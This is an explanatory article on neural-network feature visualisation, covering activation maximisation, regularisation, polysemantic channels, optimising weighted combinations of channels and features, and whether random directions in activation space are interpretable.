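# Steering feature visualisation with linear combinations of channels and layers

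## What is feature visualisation, and what is a direction in a network?

Feature visualisation is a method for finding out what a part of an artificial neural network responds to. A researcher picks the part, starts from an image of random noise, and runs an optimisation algorithm that alters the pixels until the part responds strongly. If the resulting image is full of fur, the part probably has something to do with fur. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the method and called it activation maximisation, a name that is still used.

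A simpler approach is to search a collection of photographs for those that activate the part most. But it can be hard to tell what in a photograph the part is responding to. A part that responds to dog fur will also score highly on pictures full of collars and lawns, because these often appear with dogs. Optimisation adds only what raises the activation, but it usually produces a single extreme example, while a photograph collection also shows what activates the part weakly or moderately.

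### InceptionV1 and CLIP

Much of the work on feature visualisation uses InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues built it to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet competition (*Going Deeper with Convolutions*, 2014). It takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels and has 22 layers with learned weights. Most of these layers are convolutional, which means that each applies a set of small filters at every position of a grid. A filter computes an activation by multiplying the numbers in its window by learned weights, adding the products, and replacing a negative total with zero.

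A unit is one filter applied at one position, and a channel is all the units that share a filter. A layer's output is a block of numbers with two spatial axes and one channel axis. Most of InceptionV1 consists of nine modules, which later researchers named mixed3a to mixed5b and usually treat as its layers. The output of mixed4e is 14 × 14 × 832, so it has 832 channels of 196 units each.

The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input image that can affect it. In the first convolution, this is a patch 7 pixels wide. The next step, pooling, keeps the largest value in each 3 × 3 neighbourhood and moves two places at a time, which widens the field to 11 pixels. Repeating this calculation for later layers, using the filter sizes that Szegedy and colleagues list, gives fields at most 59 pixels wide in mixed3a and 235 in mixed4b, which is wider than the whole image.

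Channels respond to different things at different depths in the network. The first layer holds mostly edge and colour-contrast filters. For the later modules, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, made an image for every channel and published the set as *Feature Visualization — Appendix*. The images show small repeated textures in mixed3a, dog eyes and bookshelves in mixed4a, wheels and palm trees in mixed4c, and animal snouts in mixed4d. This progress towards whole objects does not continue through the last module, mixed5b, where the images are mostly "nonsensical collages".

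CLIP, the other network that recurs in this literature, has an image encoder and a text encoder. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the two together on 400 million captioned images so that the vector for an image points the same way as the vector for its own caption and away from those of other captions. Some versions of the image encoder are convolutional, and others are transformers, which cut the image into patches and exchange information among all of them at every layer.

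### One optimisation run

Suppose the target is channel 11 of mixed4a. A run goes as follows.

1. Fill a 224 × 224 image with random noise.
2. Run the image through the network, whose weights stay fixed, and compute the objective: here, the mean activation of channel 11 over its 14 × 14 positions.
3. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to the image. This is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, giving the rate at which the objective would rise if that value rose.
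4. Move the image a small step along the gradient.
5. Go back to step 2, and continue for a thousand steps or more.

Each pass replaces the image *x* with *x* + η ∂*f*/∂*x*, where *f* is the objective and η is the step size. Training a network also uses gradients, but it changes the weights and keeps the images fixed.

A unit's activation can often rise simply because the input gets larger, so Erhan and colleagues looked for the input of a fixed overall size (norm) that activated the unit most, rescaling the image after every step. A first-layer unit responds linearly, so its best input is the filter itself, suitably scaled. Deeper units have no such formula, and the search may stop at a local maximum. To check for this, the team ran the search from nine random starts per unit on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12 × 12 patches of natural images. To their surprise, most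 starts led to roughly the same pattern. Results vary more in larger networks, where one channel can yield several quite different images.

### Objectives

The loop works for any objective that has a gradient, and four are standard. In the table, *a*(*i*, *j*, *c*) is the activation of channel *c* at position (*i*, *j*).

| Target | Objective to raise | Typical image |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | *a*(*i*, *j*, *c*) at one position | One copy of the pattern, inside the unit's receptive field |
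| Channel | Sum or mean of *a*(*i*, *j*, *c*) over all positions | The pattern repeated across the image |
| Whole layer | Sum of *a*(*i*, *j*, *c*)² over all positions and channels | An exaggeration of whatever already activates the layer |
| Class logit | The score of one class before the final softmax | Features that count as evidence for the class |

DeepDream, the 2015 Google technique that filled photographs with dogs and eyes, uses the whole-layer objective. Its effect comes from squaring each activation *a*. The derivative of *a*² is 2*a*, so the units that are already most active get the strongest push.

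When visualising a class, maximising its logit usually works better than maximising its probability. The softmax function calculates each probability from all the logits, so a class's probability can rise just because the other classes' logits fall. If two classes have logits of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.88. Lowering the second logit to −3 raises that probability to 0.99 without adding any evidence for the first class. This is the usual explanation for why logits work better, though Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert thought the softmax might just be harder to optimise through.

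### Why plain optimisation gives noise

In this bare form, the loop usually fails on a large network because the image fills with high-frequency static that activates the target strongly but means nothing to a person. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did not fully understand why, but they attributed an important part of it to pooling and to convolutions that move more than one pixel at a time. In InceptionV1's first convolution, for example, a 7-pixel-wide window moves two pixels at a time, so the pixels along any row fall alternately into four windows and three. The gradient at each pixel is the sum of contributions from all the windows that contain it, so it varies in a regular grid pattern, which thousands of steps then build into the image.

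The static is closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that cause a network to misclassify them. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, made adversarial examples with the same kind of gradient ascent, starting from photographs instead of noise. On the network ResNet50V2, this took 30 steps and changed no colour value by more than one per cent of its range. So a strong activation by itself is poor evidence that an image shows anything a person would recognise.

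One remedy is to randomly transform the image before each step. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted it by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. Static that depends on exact alignment with the grid stops producing a strong activation after such a shift, but an image of an eye can still produce one.

They also changed how the program stores the image. Instead of pixels, the optimiser adjusts the strengths of waves of different frequencies (a Fourier parameterisation), scaled so that fine detail changes more slowly than broad shapes, and with the usual correlations between colours removed. The optimiser can still produce any image, but the change affects which local maximum it reaches and how quickly. The three researchers were unsure whether the change does more than speed up the search, although it reduced the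 static even without any other remedy. Their standard recipe combined it with the random transformations and ran for 2,560 steps. Older remedies, such as blurring the image or penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, suppress real edges as well as static.

Learned priors restrict the search further. A generative model trained on real images produces the picture, and the optimiser searches only among pictures that model can make. This gives the most lifelike results, but makes it hard to tell what came from the network under study and what came from the generator. Researchers call all these remedies regularisation, and they all involve a similar trade-off. Without regularisation the result is noise, while the strictest kind returns the search to choosing among existing photographs.

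### Polysemantic channels and activation space

Even a clean image can mislead if the channel has no single meaning. The best-known case is channel 55 of mixed4e, known in the literature as unit 55. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimised several images for it at once, with an extra term in the objective that rewarded differences between the images. The images showed cats and foxes, but also cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) lists cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The lists differ slightly because both are people's interpretations of images, but both include unrelated things, so the channel is called polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated things. *Zoom In* rules out a subtle property that cats and cars might share, because the images contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets as separate items.

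They also found a hint of how such mixtures arise. A channel in mixed4c responds to cars, with windows above and wheels below. No channel in the next layer responds only to cars. Instead, the car signal is spread over several channels that respond mainly to dogs, which they call superposition. Their explanation is that this frees channels for other uses, and later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two rarely appear together. If so, the next layer does carry information about cars, but someone looking at its channels one by one would miss it or find only fragments.

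At any one position, mixed4e produces 832 activations, which form a vector in the layer's activation space, a space with one axis per channel. Channel 55 alone is a basis direction, with a weight of 1 on its own axis and 0 on all others. Any other set of weights, except all zeros, also defines a direction, and the response along it is a weighted sum of the channels' activations. Suppose that on two channels a cat gives the activations (3, 0) and a car gives (3, 3). The first channel responds equally to both, but the direction (1, −1) gives 3 for the cat and 0 for the car.

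Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert set out this framing for feature visualisation in 2017, building on experiments with random directions that Szegedy and others published in 2013. They admitted that they had almost no idea how to select meaningful directions, or whether especially meaningful ones exist. OpenAI's researchers reported a possible example in their account of CLIP's neurons. The network can often recognise a photograph taken in San Francisco, but they found no San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the information lies along a direction, or in some more complicated structure.

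### Attribution

An image made by feature visualisation shows what activates a channel, but not how much the channel contributed when the network classified a particular photograph. Attribution estimates that contribution. The version in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) multiplies a unit's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. If the activation is 3, and the Labrador logit rises by 0.5 for each increase of 1 in the activation, the attribution is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The attribution of a combination of units is the sum of their attributions, weighted in the same proportions as the units.

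The product relies on a linear approximation of the network near the current activation. Rectifiers and pooling make the network nonlinear, so setting the channel to zero could lower the logit by more or less than 1.5. The 2018 team chose the method for its simplicity and thought no existing attribution method was quite right.

### Current practice

Recent work still uses methods similar to the 2017 recipe. Zhu and Cangelosi ran 1,000 optimisation steps in a Fourier parameterisation, with random transformations, on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. They report that the transformer's images were more diffuse and that optimisation gets harder as models grow. A 2023 variant, magnitude-constrained optimisation (MACO), fixes the strength of each frequency at its average over real images and adjusts only the phase, which determines where the waves line up. According to *Back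 to the Baseline* (2025), MACO scales to the largest vision models.

The targets of feature visualisation have changed more than the optimisation loop. In *SALVE* (2025) and *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026), the target is a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a model that learns to reconstruct activations using a few directions from a large set. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, applied such models to InceptionV1, which is still a test network after more than ten years. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, maximised the predicted response of regions of the human brain. For the region associated with faces, they obtained face-like images whose predicted response was about four times that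 of a natural photograph of a face. They interpret these images as exaggerated stimuli rather than typical examples.

Results are not always good. Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, found simple activation maximisation insufficient for models of medical images. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes the more general criticism that hand-designed regularisers may introduce their own biases.

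Some recent objectives already combine channels. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) identifies the neurons that contribute to a prediction, then uses MACO to make one image that maximises the unweighted sum of their activations.

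## How is a weighted sum of channels turned into an image?

To visualise a combination of channels from one layer, a researcher gives each channel a weight and runs the usual optimisation loop on the weighted sum of their activations. Let *h* be the vector of activations that the layer produces at one position, with one entry for each of its *k* channels, and let *v* be the vector of weights. The standard objective is their dot product:

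*h*·*v* = *h*₁*v*₁ + *h*₂*v*₂ + … + *h*ₖ*v*ₖ

If one weight is 1 and the others are 0, this is the objective for a single unit. Averaging the dot product over all positions fills the image with the pattern, as the channel objective does.

The gradient of a weighted sum is the same weighted sum of the channels' gradients. Suppose brightening a pixel would raise channel 1 at a rate of 0.4 and lower channel 2 at a rate of 0.1. With weights of 1 and 2, the combined rate is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the optimiser brightens the pixel. With weights of 1 and 5, the rate is −0.1, so the optimiser darkens it. One backward pass gives the combined rate for every pixel, so a sum of 500 channels takes about as long to optimise as a single channel.

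In the best-known example, *Feature Visualization* added a channel that responds to black-and-white images to one that responds to mosaics, which produced a black-and-white mosaic. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert compared this to Word2Vec, which turns words into vectors whose sums and differences often have a sensible meaning. Many pairs of features are harder to combine, but this pair probably works so neatly because colour and pattern are separate properties, and a single patch of an image can have both.

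### Only the direction of the weights matters

Doubling every weight doubles the score of every image, so the same image still scores highest. The weights (1, 2) and (10, 20) therefore define the same target direction. Multiplying the weights by a negative number reverses the ranking. If the objective contains a second term, such as a penalty on noise, the size of the weights matters because larger weights make the penalty count for less.

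With two channels, this leaves only a circle of directions to explore, so a single angle φ gives both weights, sin φ for one channel and cos φ for the other. Malov (2025), in *Neuron Activations to CLIP Embeddings*, swept this circle in a small course project. He had first planned a grid of weight pairs, then realised that many of them would produce the same image. He optimised an image for each of a series of angles, played the images in order as an animation, and noticed four distinct phases. He guessed that the phase depends on which neuron has the larger absolute weight and on whether the optimiser is raising or lowering that neuron's activation.

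Malov also used CLIP to turn each image into a vector of 768 numbers, then projected these vectors onto two dimensions. The points formed a ring with three clusters. Images that change gradually and return to where they started would be expected to form a ring. When he plotted the two coordinates with the largest variance instead, the loop became tangled, but the three clusters remained. He did not explain why there were four phases but only three clusters, and he tested just one pair of neurons.

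An angle is also hard to interpret if the channels have different scales. If one channel typically reaches 100 and the other only 10, equal weights put most of the emphasis on the first.

### Rewarding direction as well as size

The dot product depends on the size of the activations as well as their proportions, so it can be higher for an image that barely activates one of the channels. For example, with equal weights scaled to length 1, *v* = (1, 1)/√2, image A with activations (14, 2) has a dot product of 16/√2 ≈ 11.3, while image B with activations (6, 6) has a dot product of 12/√2 ≈ 8.5.

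For their activation atlases, which are maps made up of many such images, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, used an objective that puts more emphasis on the angle between *h* and *v*:

(*h*·*v*)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖*h*‖ ‖*v*‖)ⁿ

Here ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*. The expression equals the dot product multiplied by the *n*th power of the cosine similarity. The cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it doesn't depend on their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the example, it is 0.8 for image A and 1 for image B.

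| Power *n* | Image A, (14, 2) | Image B, (6, 6) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain dot product) | 11.3 | 8.5 | A |
| 1 | 9.1 | 8.5 | A |
| 2 | 7.2 | 8.5 | B |
| 4 | 4.6 | 8.5 | B |

The balanced image does not win until *n* = 2. The higher the power, the larger the dot product an image needs to make up for poor alignment. To match a perfectly aligned image, one with a cosine similarity of 0.8 needs a dot product 25 per cent larger at *n* = 1, 56 per cent larger at *n* = 2 and 144 per cent larger at *n* = 4. Doubling *v* still doubles every score, so the length of the weight vector does not affect which image wins.

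Cosine similarity alone would not work, because an image that produces (0.06, 0.06) is perfectly aligned with *v* but hardly activates either channel. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) gave this reason for multiplying the two measures in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*. They also used an even power to avoid a problem with signs. Before the rectifier (ReLU) replaces negative values with zero, an image may produce (−6, −6). Its dot product is −8.5 and its cosine similarity is −1, so at *n* = 1 the two minus signs cancel and the score is +8.5. The exact opposite of the target then scores as highly as image B. At *n* = 2 the score stays negative, at −8.5.

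There is no standard value of *n*. *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2020), which studied how to recover the weights from a finished image, used 2 and took the largest activation in each 3 × 3 neighbourhood before averaging over the image. *Simple Activation Atlas*, the code published with the atlases, uses 4 and handles the signs differently, by replacing any cosine value below 0.1 with 0.1.

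However, that code averages the products of activations and weights instead of adding them, and it never divides by the length of the weight vector, so it does not compute a true cosine. For mixed4c, which has 512 channels, the computed value is the true cosine multiplied by ‖*v*‖/512. If the weight vector is shorter than about 51, this value can never exceed 0.1, and the objective is just the dot product multiplied by a constant. The same power can therefore have quite different effects in two implementations.

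### Whitening the activation space

Carter and colleagues made a second change, whitening, which "unstretches" the cloud that activations from a large set of images form in activation space. The cloud is stretched because some channels have much larger activations than others, and some tend to be active together.

*Simple Activation Atlas* first computes a matrix *C*, whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the average product of channels *i* and *j* over a large sample of activations. The code does not subtract the channels' means before multiplying them. It then multiplies the target vector *v* by the inverse of *C*, so the dot product becomes *h*·(*C*⁻¹*v*).

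Suppose the average squared activation is 100 for channel 1 and 4 for channel 2, and the average of their product is zero. (This requires activations taken before the rectifier, because those can be negative.) Typical activations are then about 10 and 2. If the target is *v* = (10, 2), the plain dot product gives channel 1 five times the weight of channel 2, although both are at their typical levels. Whitening changes the weights to (10/100, 2/4) = (0.1, 0.5). An activation of 10 in channel 1 now adds 1 to the score, and so does an activation of 2 in channel 2.

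Whitening has a less obvious effect on channels that are active together. If two channels each have an average squared activation of 1, and their product averages 0.9, whitening changes a target of (1, 0), which specifies channel 1 alone, to roughly (5.3, −4.7). The optimiser now favours an image that activates channel 1 without activating channel 2. This may bring out what is distinctive about a channel, but it also changes the target considerably and introduces a negative weight that the researcher did not choose.

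Carter and colleagues found that whitening can improve the images, but said they did not yet fully understand why. One possible reason is that raw activations from many different images share a large common component. Without whitening, the optimiser can score well by increasing that component, so images for different targets may look alike. This would explain the benefit better for atlases, whose targets are averages of real activations, than for targets with only one or two channels.

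### Negative weights

A negative weight makes the objective increase as a channel's activation falls, as with the direction (1, −1) in the earlier example of cats and cars. Its effect on the image depends on whether the objective uses activations from before or after the rectifier.

Activations after the rectifier are never below zero, so a negative weight can push a channel down to zero but no lower. If all the weights are negative, the best possible score is zero, and any image that leaves all the chosen channels inactive achieves it. If the weights have mixed signs, the activations can never line up fully with the target. For *v* = (1, −1)/√2, the closest possible activations have the form (*a*, 0), with a cosine similarity of 0.71.

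If a channel is measured before the rectifier, the optimiser can keep lowering its value and will eventually produce an image of whatever inhibits the channel most. Hamblin and colleagues questioned what such images mean, because the rectifier sets slightly negative and very negative values alike to zero. A network therefore has no obvious reason to learn a meaningful opposite for each feature.

The researchers tested whether people could recognise these opposites. Each of 48 participants saw six crops of photographs that strongly activated a direction in InceptionV1. They then looked at nine more crops and picked the one they expected to activate the direction most, followed by the one they expected to inhibit it most. The test covered 15 directions in each of three layers. People identified the activating crop well in all three layers, but they were significantly better at identifying the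 inhibiting crop in the first layer than in mixed4a or mixed5a. The opposite is easy to imagine in the first layer because it is roughly the same pattern with the colours swapped, so orange above black becomes black above orange. In later layers, the pairing looked arbitrary to the researchers.

This is evidence against reading the image for −*v* as the opposite of the image for *v*, at least beyond the early layers, but not against using negative weights alongside positive ones, as networks themselves do. In the ImageNet models that the team examined, slightly more than half of the learned weights were negative. According to the team, these weights stop a feature from responding to images that match it only partly. A banana detector, for instance, needs something to keep it from responding to a duck's bill.

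### Blends, shared scenes and single winners

An image optimised for two features may blend them into one object with properties of both, show them side by side, or show only one of them.

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues obtained all of these results in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016). They worked with pairs of neurons in the output layer of an image classifier and used a generative model to keep the images realistic. When they simply added the two activations, one neuron often dominated the image. For example, if the bell pepper neuron was easier to activate than the candle neuron, the image showed a bell pepper and no candles.

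Their solution was to subtract from the sum a penalty proportional to the gap between the two activations. Activations of (14, 2) have a sum of 16 and a gap of 12, while (6, 6) has a sum of 12 and no gap, so the balanced image scores higher once the penalty's weight exceeds one third. The penalty always favours equal activations, whereas the cosine-weighted objective can favour any ratio the researcher chooses.

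With the penalty in place, the results varied with the pair. Many of the published examples involve the brambling, a small finch:

| Neurons | Image | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| Brambling and goldfish | A red brambling | Blend |
| Brambling and gazelle | A brambling with a gazelle's horns | Blend |
| Brambling and dining table | A brambling sitting on a table | Both in one scene |
| Brambling and apron | An apron with a brambling printed on it | Both in one scene |
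| Candles and prison | The outside of a prison at night | New facet of one feature |

Nguyen and colleagues thought results like the last one showed a facet of the neuron that did not appear when they optimised it alone. Optimising the candle and American lobster neurons together similarly produced people eating lobster from a plate, rather than a burning lobster. But the generative model may contribute as much as the classifier to making these scenes sensible.

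A weighted sum can be highest when only one feature is present. Suppose that channel 1 can reach 16 by itself and channel 2 can reach 10, and that bringing one channel closer to its maximum lowers the other by an equal share of its maximum. An even compromise gives (8, 5), with a sum of 13, which is less than the 16 from channel 1 alone. Adjusting the weights does not help. If channel 1 has a weight of 1, the weighted sum is highest with channel 1 alone when the weight of channel 2 is below 1.6, and with channel 2 alone when it is above 1.6. With equal weights and *n* = 2, the cosine-weighted objective favours the compromise, giving 8.7 for (8, 5) and 5.7 for (16, 0).

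Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models*, used a more systematic version of the sweep around the circle to measure how real pairs of InceptionV1 neurons trade off. They first optimised each neuron alone and set its scale from the activation it reached. Then they optimised images for 60 evenly spaced angles, using the cosine-weighted objective with *n* = 4, and repeated this from five random starts. They compared the results with the neurons' responses to ImageNet photographs.

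In one early layer, the two neurons whose responses to photographs were most negatively correlated responded to gratings with opposite orientations. The optimiser could make either neuron active, or make both negative, but it had great difficulty making both positive at once. Both signals would pass the rectifier only if both were positive, and the researchers suggested that the network had learned to prevent this. The optimiser could make both neurons positive in other negatively correlated pairs, so features that rarely appear together in photographs can still be combined in some cases.

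Uncorrelated pairs also differed from each other. One pair traded off roughly linearly, as in the calculation above, so an equal mixture would leave each neuron at about half its maximum. In another pair, both neurons could be strongly active together with little reduction in either. Photographs alone would not have shown this difference. However, the study shows only a few pairs, and five failed searches do not prove that a combination is impossible.

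Whether two features appear side by side also depends on where the objective measures them. Suppose an image produces (12, 0) on its left half and (0, 12) on its right half. If the objective averages the activations over the image first, it gets (6, 6), which scores 8.5 at *n* = 2 because the two channels are balanced. If it scores every position and then averages the scores, it gets only 4.2, because neither half contains both features. The second method therefore favours a blend of the features, while the first allows them to sit side by side. Under the plain dot product, both methods give 8.5. To test whether two channels can be active at the same place, a researcher should therefore use an objective that scores individual positions.

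### Interpolating between two channels

Interpolating between two channels produces a series of images. The objective for each image is (1 − *t*)*a* + *t* *b*, where *a* and *b* are the two channel objectives and *t* runs from 0 to 1. The direction turns through a quarter circle, but equal steps in *t* give unequal changes in angle. Values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 correspond to angles of about 0, 18, 45, 72 and 90 degrees.

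If each frame starts from its own random noise, an eye may be at the top left in one frame and at the bottom right in the next. These layout changes can hide the smaller changes that come from the weights. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used two remedies together. They added a small alignment term to the objective, which rewards frames for producing similar activations in lower layers, and they let the frames share part of their image parameters.

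Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues explained the sharing in *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018). Frame *i* is

*P*ᵢ = σ(*U*ᵢ + *S*)

where *U*ᵢ is a full-resolution image that belongs to that frame alone, *S* is a shared image, usually of lower resolution, and σ is a function that squeezes every value into the range from 0 to 1. All the frames contribute to the gradient of *S*, so it tends to settle on a layout that suits them all, and each *U*ᵢ adds what is specific to its own weights.

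They illustrated the effect with two numbers, *x* and *y*. The optimiser minimises (*z*² − 1)² for each number *z*, which has equally good solutions at 1 and −1. From independent random starts, the two numbers end up with the same sign half the time. If they contain a shared part, changing that part moves both in the same direction, so their signs match more often. The solutions stay the same, but a larger share of starting points leads to those with matching signs.

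The alignment term changes the objective itself, so each frame depends partly on its neighbours and is no longer simply the best image for its own weights. If two channels trade off linearly, independent frames should show one feature until the weights reach the tipping point and then switch to the other. Alignment could turn this switch into a gradual change, so a smooth sequence does not by itself show that the network supports the intermediate images. To check this, a researcher would need to record both activations in every frame or repeat the series without the alignment term.

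### Combining two features in text

One feature can also take over when the input is text. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins dealt with this problem in *ADAPT* (February 2026), a method for writing prompts that strongly activate chosen features in a language model. Their features came from sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

With text, the optimiser cannot simply follow a gradient as it does with pixels, because text is made of separate tokens (words or parts of words) and cannot be changed in small steps. ADAPT begins with a beam search, which extends many short prompts one token at a time and keeps the best. It then improves ten prompts over 25 rounds by replacing tokens. In about half of the rounds it uses gradients to estimate which replacements would help, and in the others it samples replacements from the language model's predictions. ADAPT keeps the prompts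 in three groups and always retains the best from each, so that minor variations of one prompt do not crowd out the rest. It penalises unnatural text more heavily as the search goes on.

The main tests involved one feature at a time. On 486 features from six layers, ADAPT found a stronger activation than Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method first developed for attacking language models, in 70.4 per cent of cases. It beat EPO in 78.6 per cent of cases and BEAST in 84.0 per cent. Three raters, one of them an author, judged prompts for 60 features and found ADAPT's easier to interpret than GCG's.

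For two features with activations *a* and *b*, Cardoso and colleagues maximised what they call an L0.1 norm:

(*a*⁰·¹ + *b*⁰·¹)¹⁰

Because each activation is raised to such a small power, a small increase from zero adds far more to the score than the same increase in an activation that is already large. The following table scores three pairs of activations under this objective and the earlier ones. Scores are comparable only within a row.

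| Objective | (16, 0) | (14, 2) | (6, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| Sum minus half the gap | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Cosine-weighted, equal weights, *n* = 2 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 8.5 |
| L0.1 norm | 16 | about 5,680 | 6,144 |

The L0.1 norm is only slightly higher for (6, 6) than for (14, 2), but maximising it almost rules out leaving one feature inactive. It therefore suits a search for prompts that contain both features in any proportion, but is less suitable for finding a particular ratio because the objective does not specify a target direction.

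The team published three examples, all from layer 25. Combining a feature for the Marvel films with one for words such as "bit" and "little" gave a prompt containing "Avengers is bits". Combining the Marvel feature with one for magnets gave "Stark magnet", after the character Tony Stark. The third example combined the magnet feature with one for the token "syn". The team could not combine some other pairs. ADAPT measures both features at the same token, and there may be no token that activates both if each responds only to its own narrow set. This resembles the two opposite gratings in InceptionV1.

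Cardoso and colleagues called this part of the work a brief experiment. They gave no activation scores for the two-feature prompts, so the 70.4 per cent result applies only to single features. They also did not compare the L0.1 norm with a plain sum.

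## How large is the space of directions, and how can it be searched?

In the combinations described so far, a person chose the channels or features before the optimiser started. There are too many possible combinations to try them all. The layer mixed4c has 512 channels, and *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks* reports a time of 17.3 seconds for one optimised image of this layer, measured in 2020 on a GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. Newer hardware is faster, so the times below are only illustrations.

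| Channels combined | Possible sets | Time for one image of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 2.5 hours |
| 2 | 130,816 | 26 days |
| 3 | 22,238,720 | 12 years |
| 4 | about 2.83 billion | about 1,550 years |

There are 512 × 511 / 2 pairs, because the order of the two channels doesn't matter. A card a hundred times faster would finish the triples in about six weeks, but the sets of four would still take more than 15 years.

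These counts leave out the choice of weights. Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle's sweep used 60 angles and five random starts, or 300 images per pair. Doing the same for every pair in mixed4c would take about 21 years.

Most directions involve far more than four channels. Drawing 512 random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero and scaling the list to length 1 gives a random direction. A typical weight is about 0.04 and the largest is usually about 0.14, so no channel dominates. Two such directions are almost always close to perpendicular, with about two thirds of pairs between 87.5 and 92.5 degrees apart. The chance that a random direction comes within 45 degrees of any particular one is less than 1 in 10⁷⁵. Random sampling will therefore never get near a meaningful direction if only a few million exist, though there is much less need to search if nearly all directions are meaningful.

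### Are random directions meaningful?

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues compared single units with random directions. They searched held-out images instead of optimising new ones, picking out those whose activations had the largest dot product with each direction. They tried this on a small network trained on handwritten digits and on AlexNet, the photograph classifier that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. The images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a unit. In the digit network, for instance, one unit picked out digits with a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. The team concluded that single units are no better than a random basis for finding out what a layer represents.

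This was a weak test, because the researchers judged the rows of images themselves and published examples without counts. The images that score highest along a direction also have something in common by construction, since their activations all lie far along it. With only ten digits, such a row can easily consist of one digit, and a person will then find a shared stroke.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the human judgement with a computed score. They assembled Broden, a collection of images labelled with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most labels mark the exact pixels where a concept appears. For each channel, the team found the image regions with the top 0.5 per cent of its activations and compared them with each concept's labelled regions. The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover.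 If a channel's regions cover 100 pixels, a concept covers 400, and they share 40, the score is 40/460, or about 0.09. Any score above 0.04 counted as a match, which is lenient, though the team reports that other thresholds left the ranking of networks unchanged.

They then took a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places and rotated the activation space of its last convolutional layer, replacing the 256 channels with 256 random perpendicular directions. A rotation loses no information, because the next layer could reverse it. But the number of different concepts that matched at least one direction fell by 80 per cent. It fell less with smaller rotations. If interpretable concepts lay along most directions, the number should have stayed about the same.

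The two results conflict less than they seem to. Broden contains only labelled concepts, so a direction that responds to a coherent but unlabelled pattern scores nothing. The count is also of distinct concepts, so ten directions that match "sky" add only one. And a fifth of the concepts remained after the rotation. One plausible reason is that activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a random direction has a small component along those that vary most.

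Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had a similar impression, writing in *Feature Visualization* that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than channels. They gave no rates, and they hand-picked the random directions in their figure for looking interpretable. Of the three comparisons, only the rotation experiment measured a difference, and only for one layer of one network.

### Why channels might be special

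The rectifier treats each channel separately, which may be what makes the channel axes special. For example, it turns the activations (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the space is first rotated by 45 degrees, the same point has the coordinates (1.41, 0), which the rectifier doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The order of rotation and rectification therefore matters. Shuffling the channels, or multiplying each by a positive number, doesn't cause this problem, because the next layer can undo the change by adjusting its weights.

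*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) describes an experiment on a five-layer network for small photographs. The researchers either randomly rotated the values entering one rectifier or shuffled and rescaled the channels. They then froze the network up to that point and trained the remaining layers for another 50 epochs. Rotation reduced accuracy significantly more than shuffling and rescaling did.

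They then repeated the *Network Dissection* experiment on ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network. Each of its blocks adds its output to a running total, and a rectifier normally follows each addition. Rotation reduced the number of interpretable directions in the ordinary version, as it had in AlexNet, but made no difference in a version without those rectifiers. Rotation increased the number in ConvNeXt, a newer network that also has no activation function at that point. However, both networks without the activation function had far fewer interpretable directions to begin with.

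The preference for channels seems to vary across a network, and is strongest just after an operation that handles channels one at a time. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) also found that activation functions create preferred axes, which need not be the channel axes. A researcher visualising a layer without a channel-by-channel operation has less reason to start from single channels.

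Later work has compared axes between networks instead of asking people to interpret them. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues mathematically that the task can determine the axes. The argument concerns the smallest networks that can solve a hard task. If two such networks agree at the last layer up to a linear transformation, they must also share individual axes in the earlier layers.

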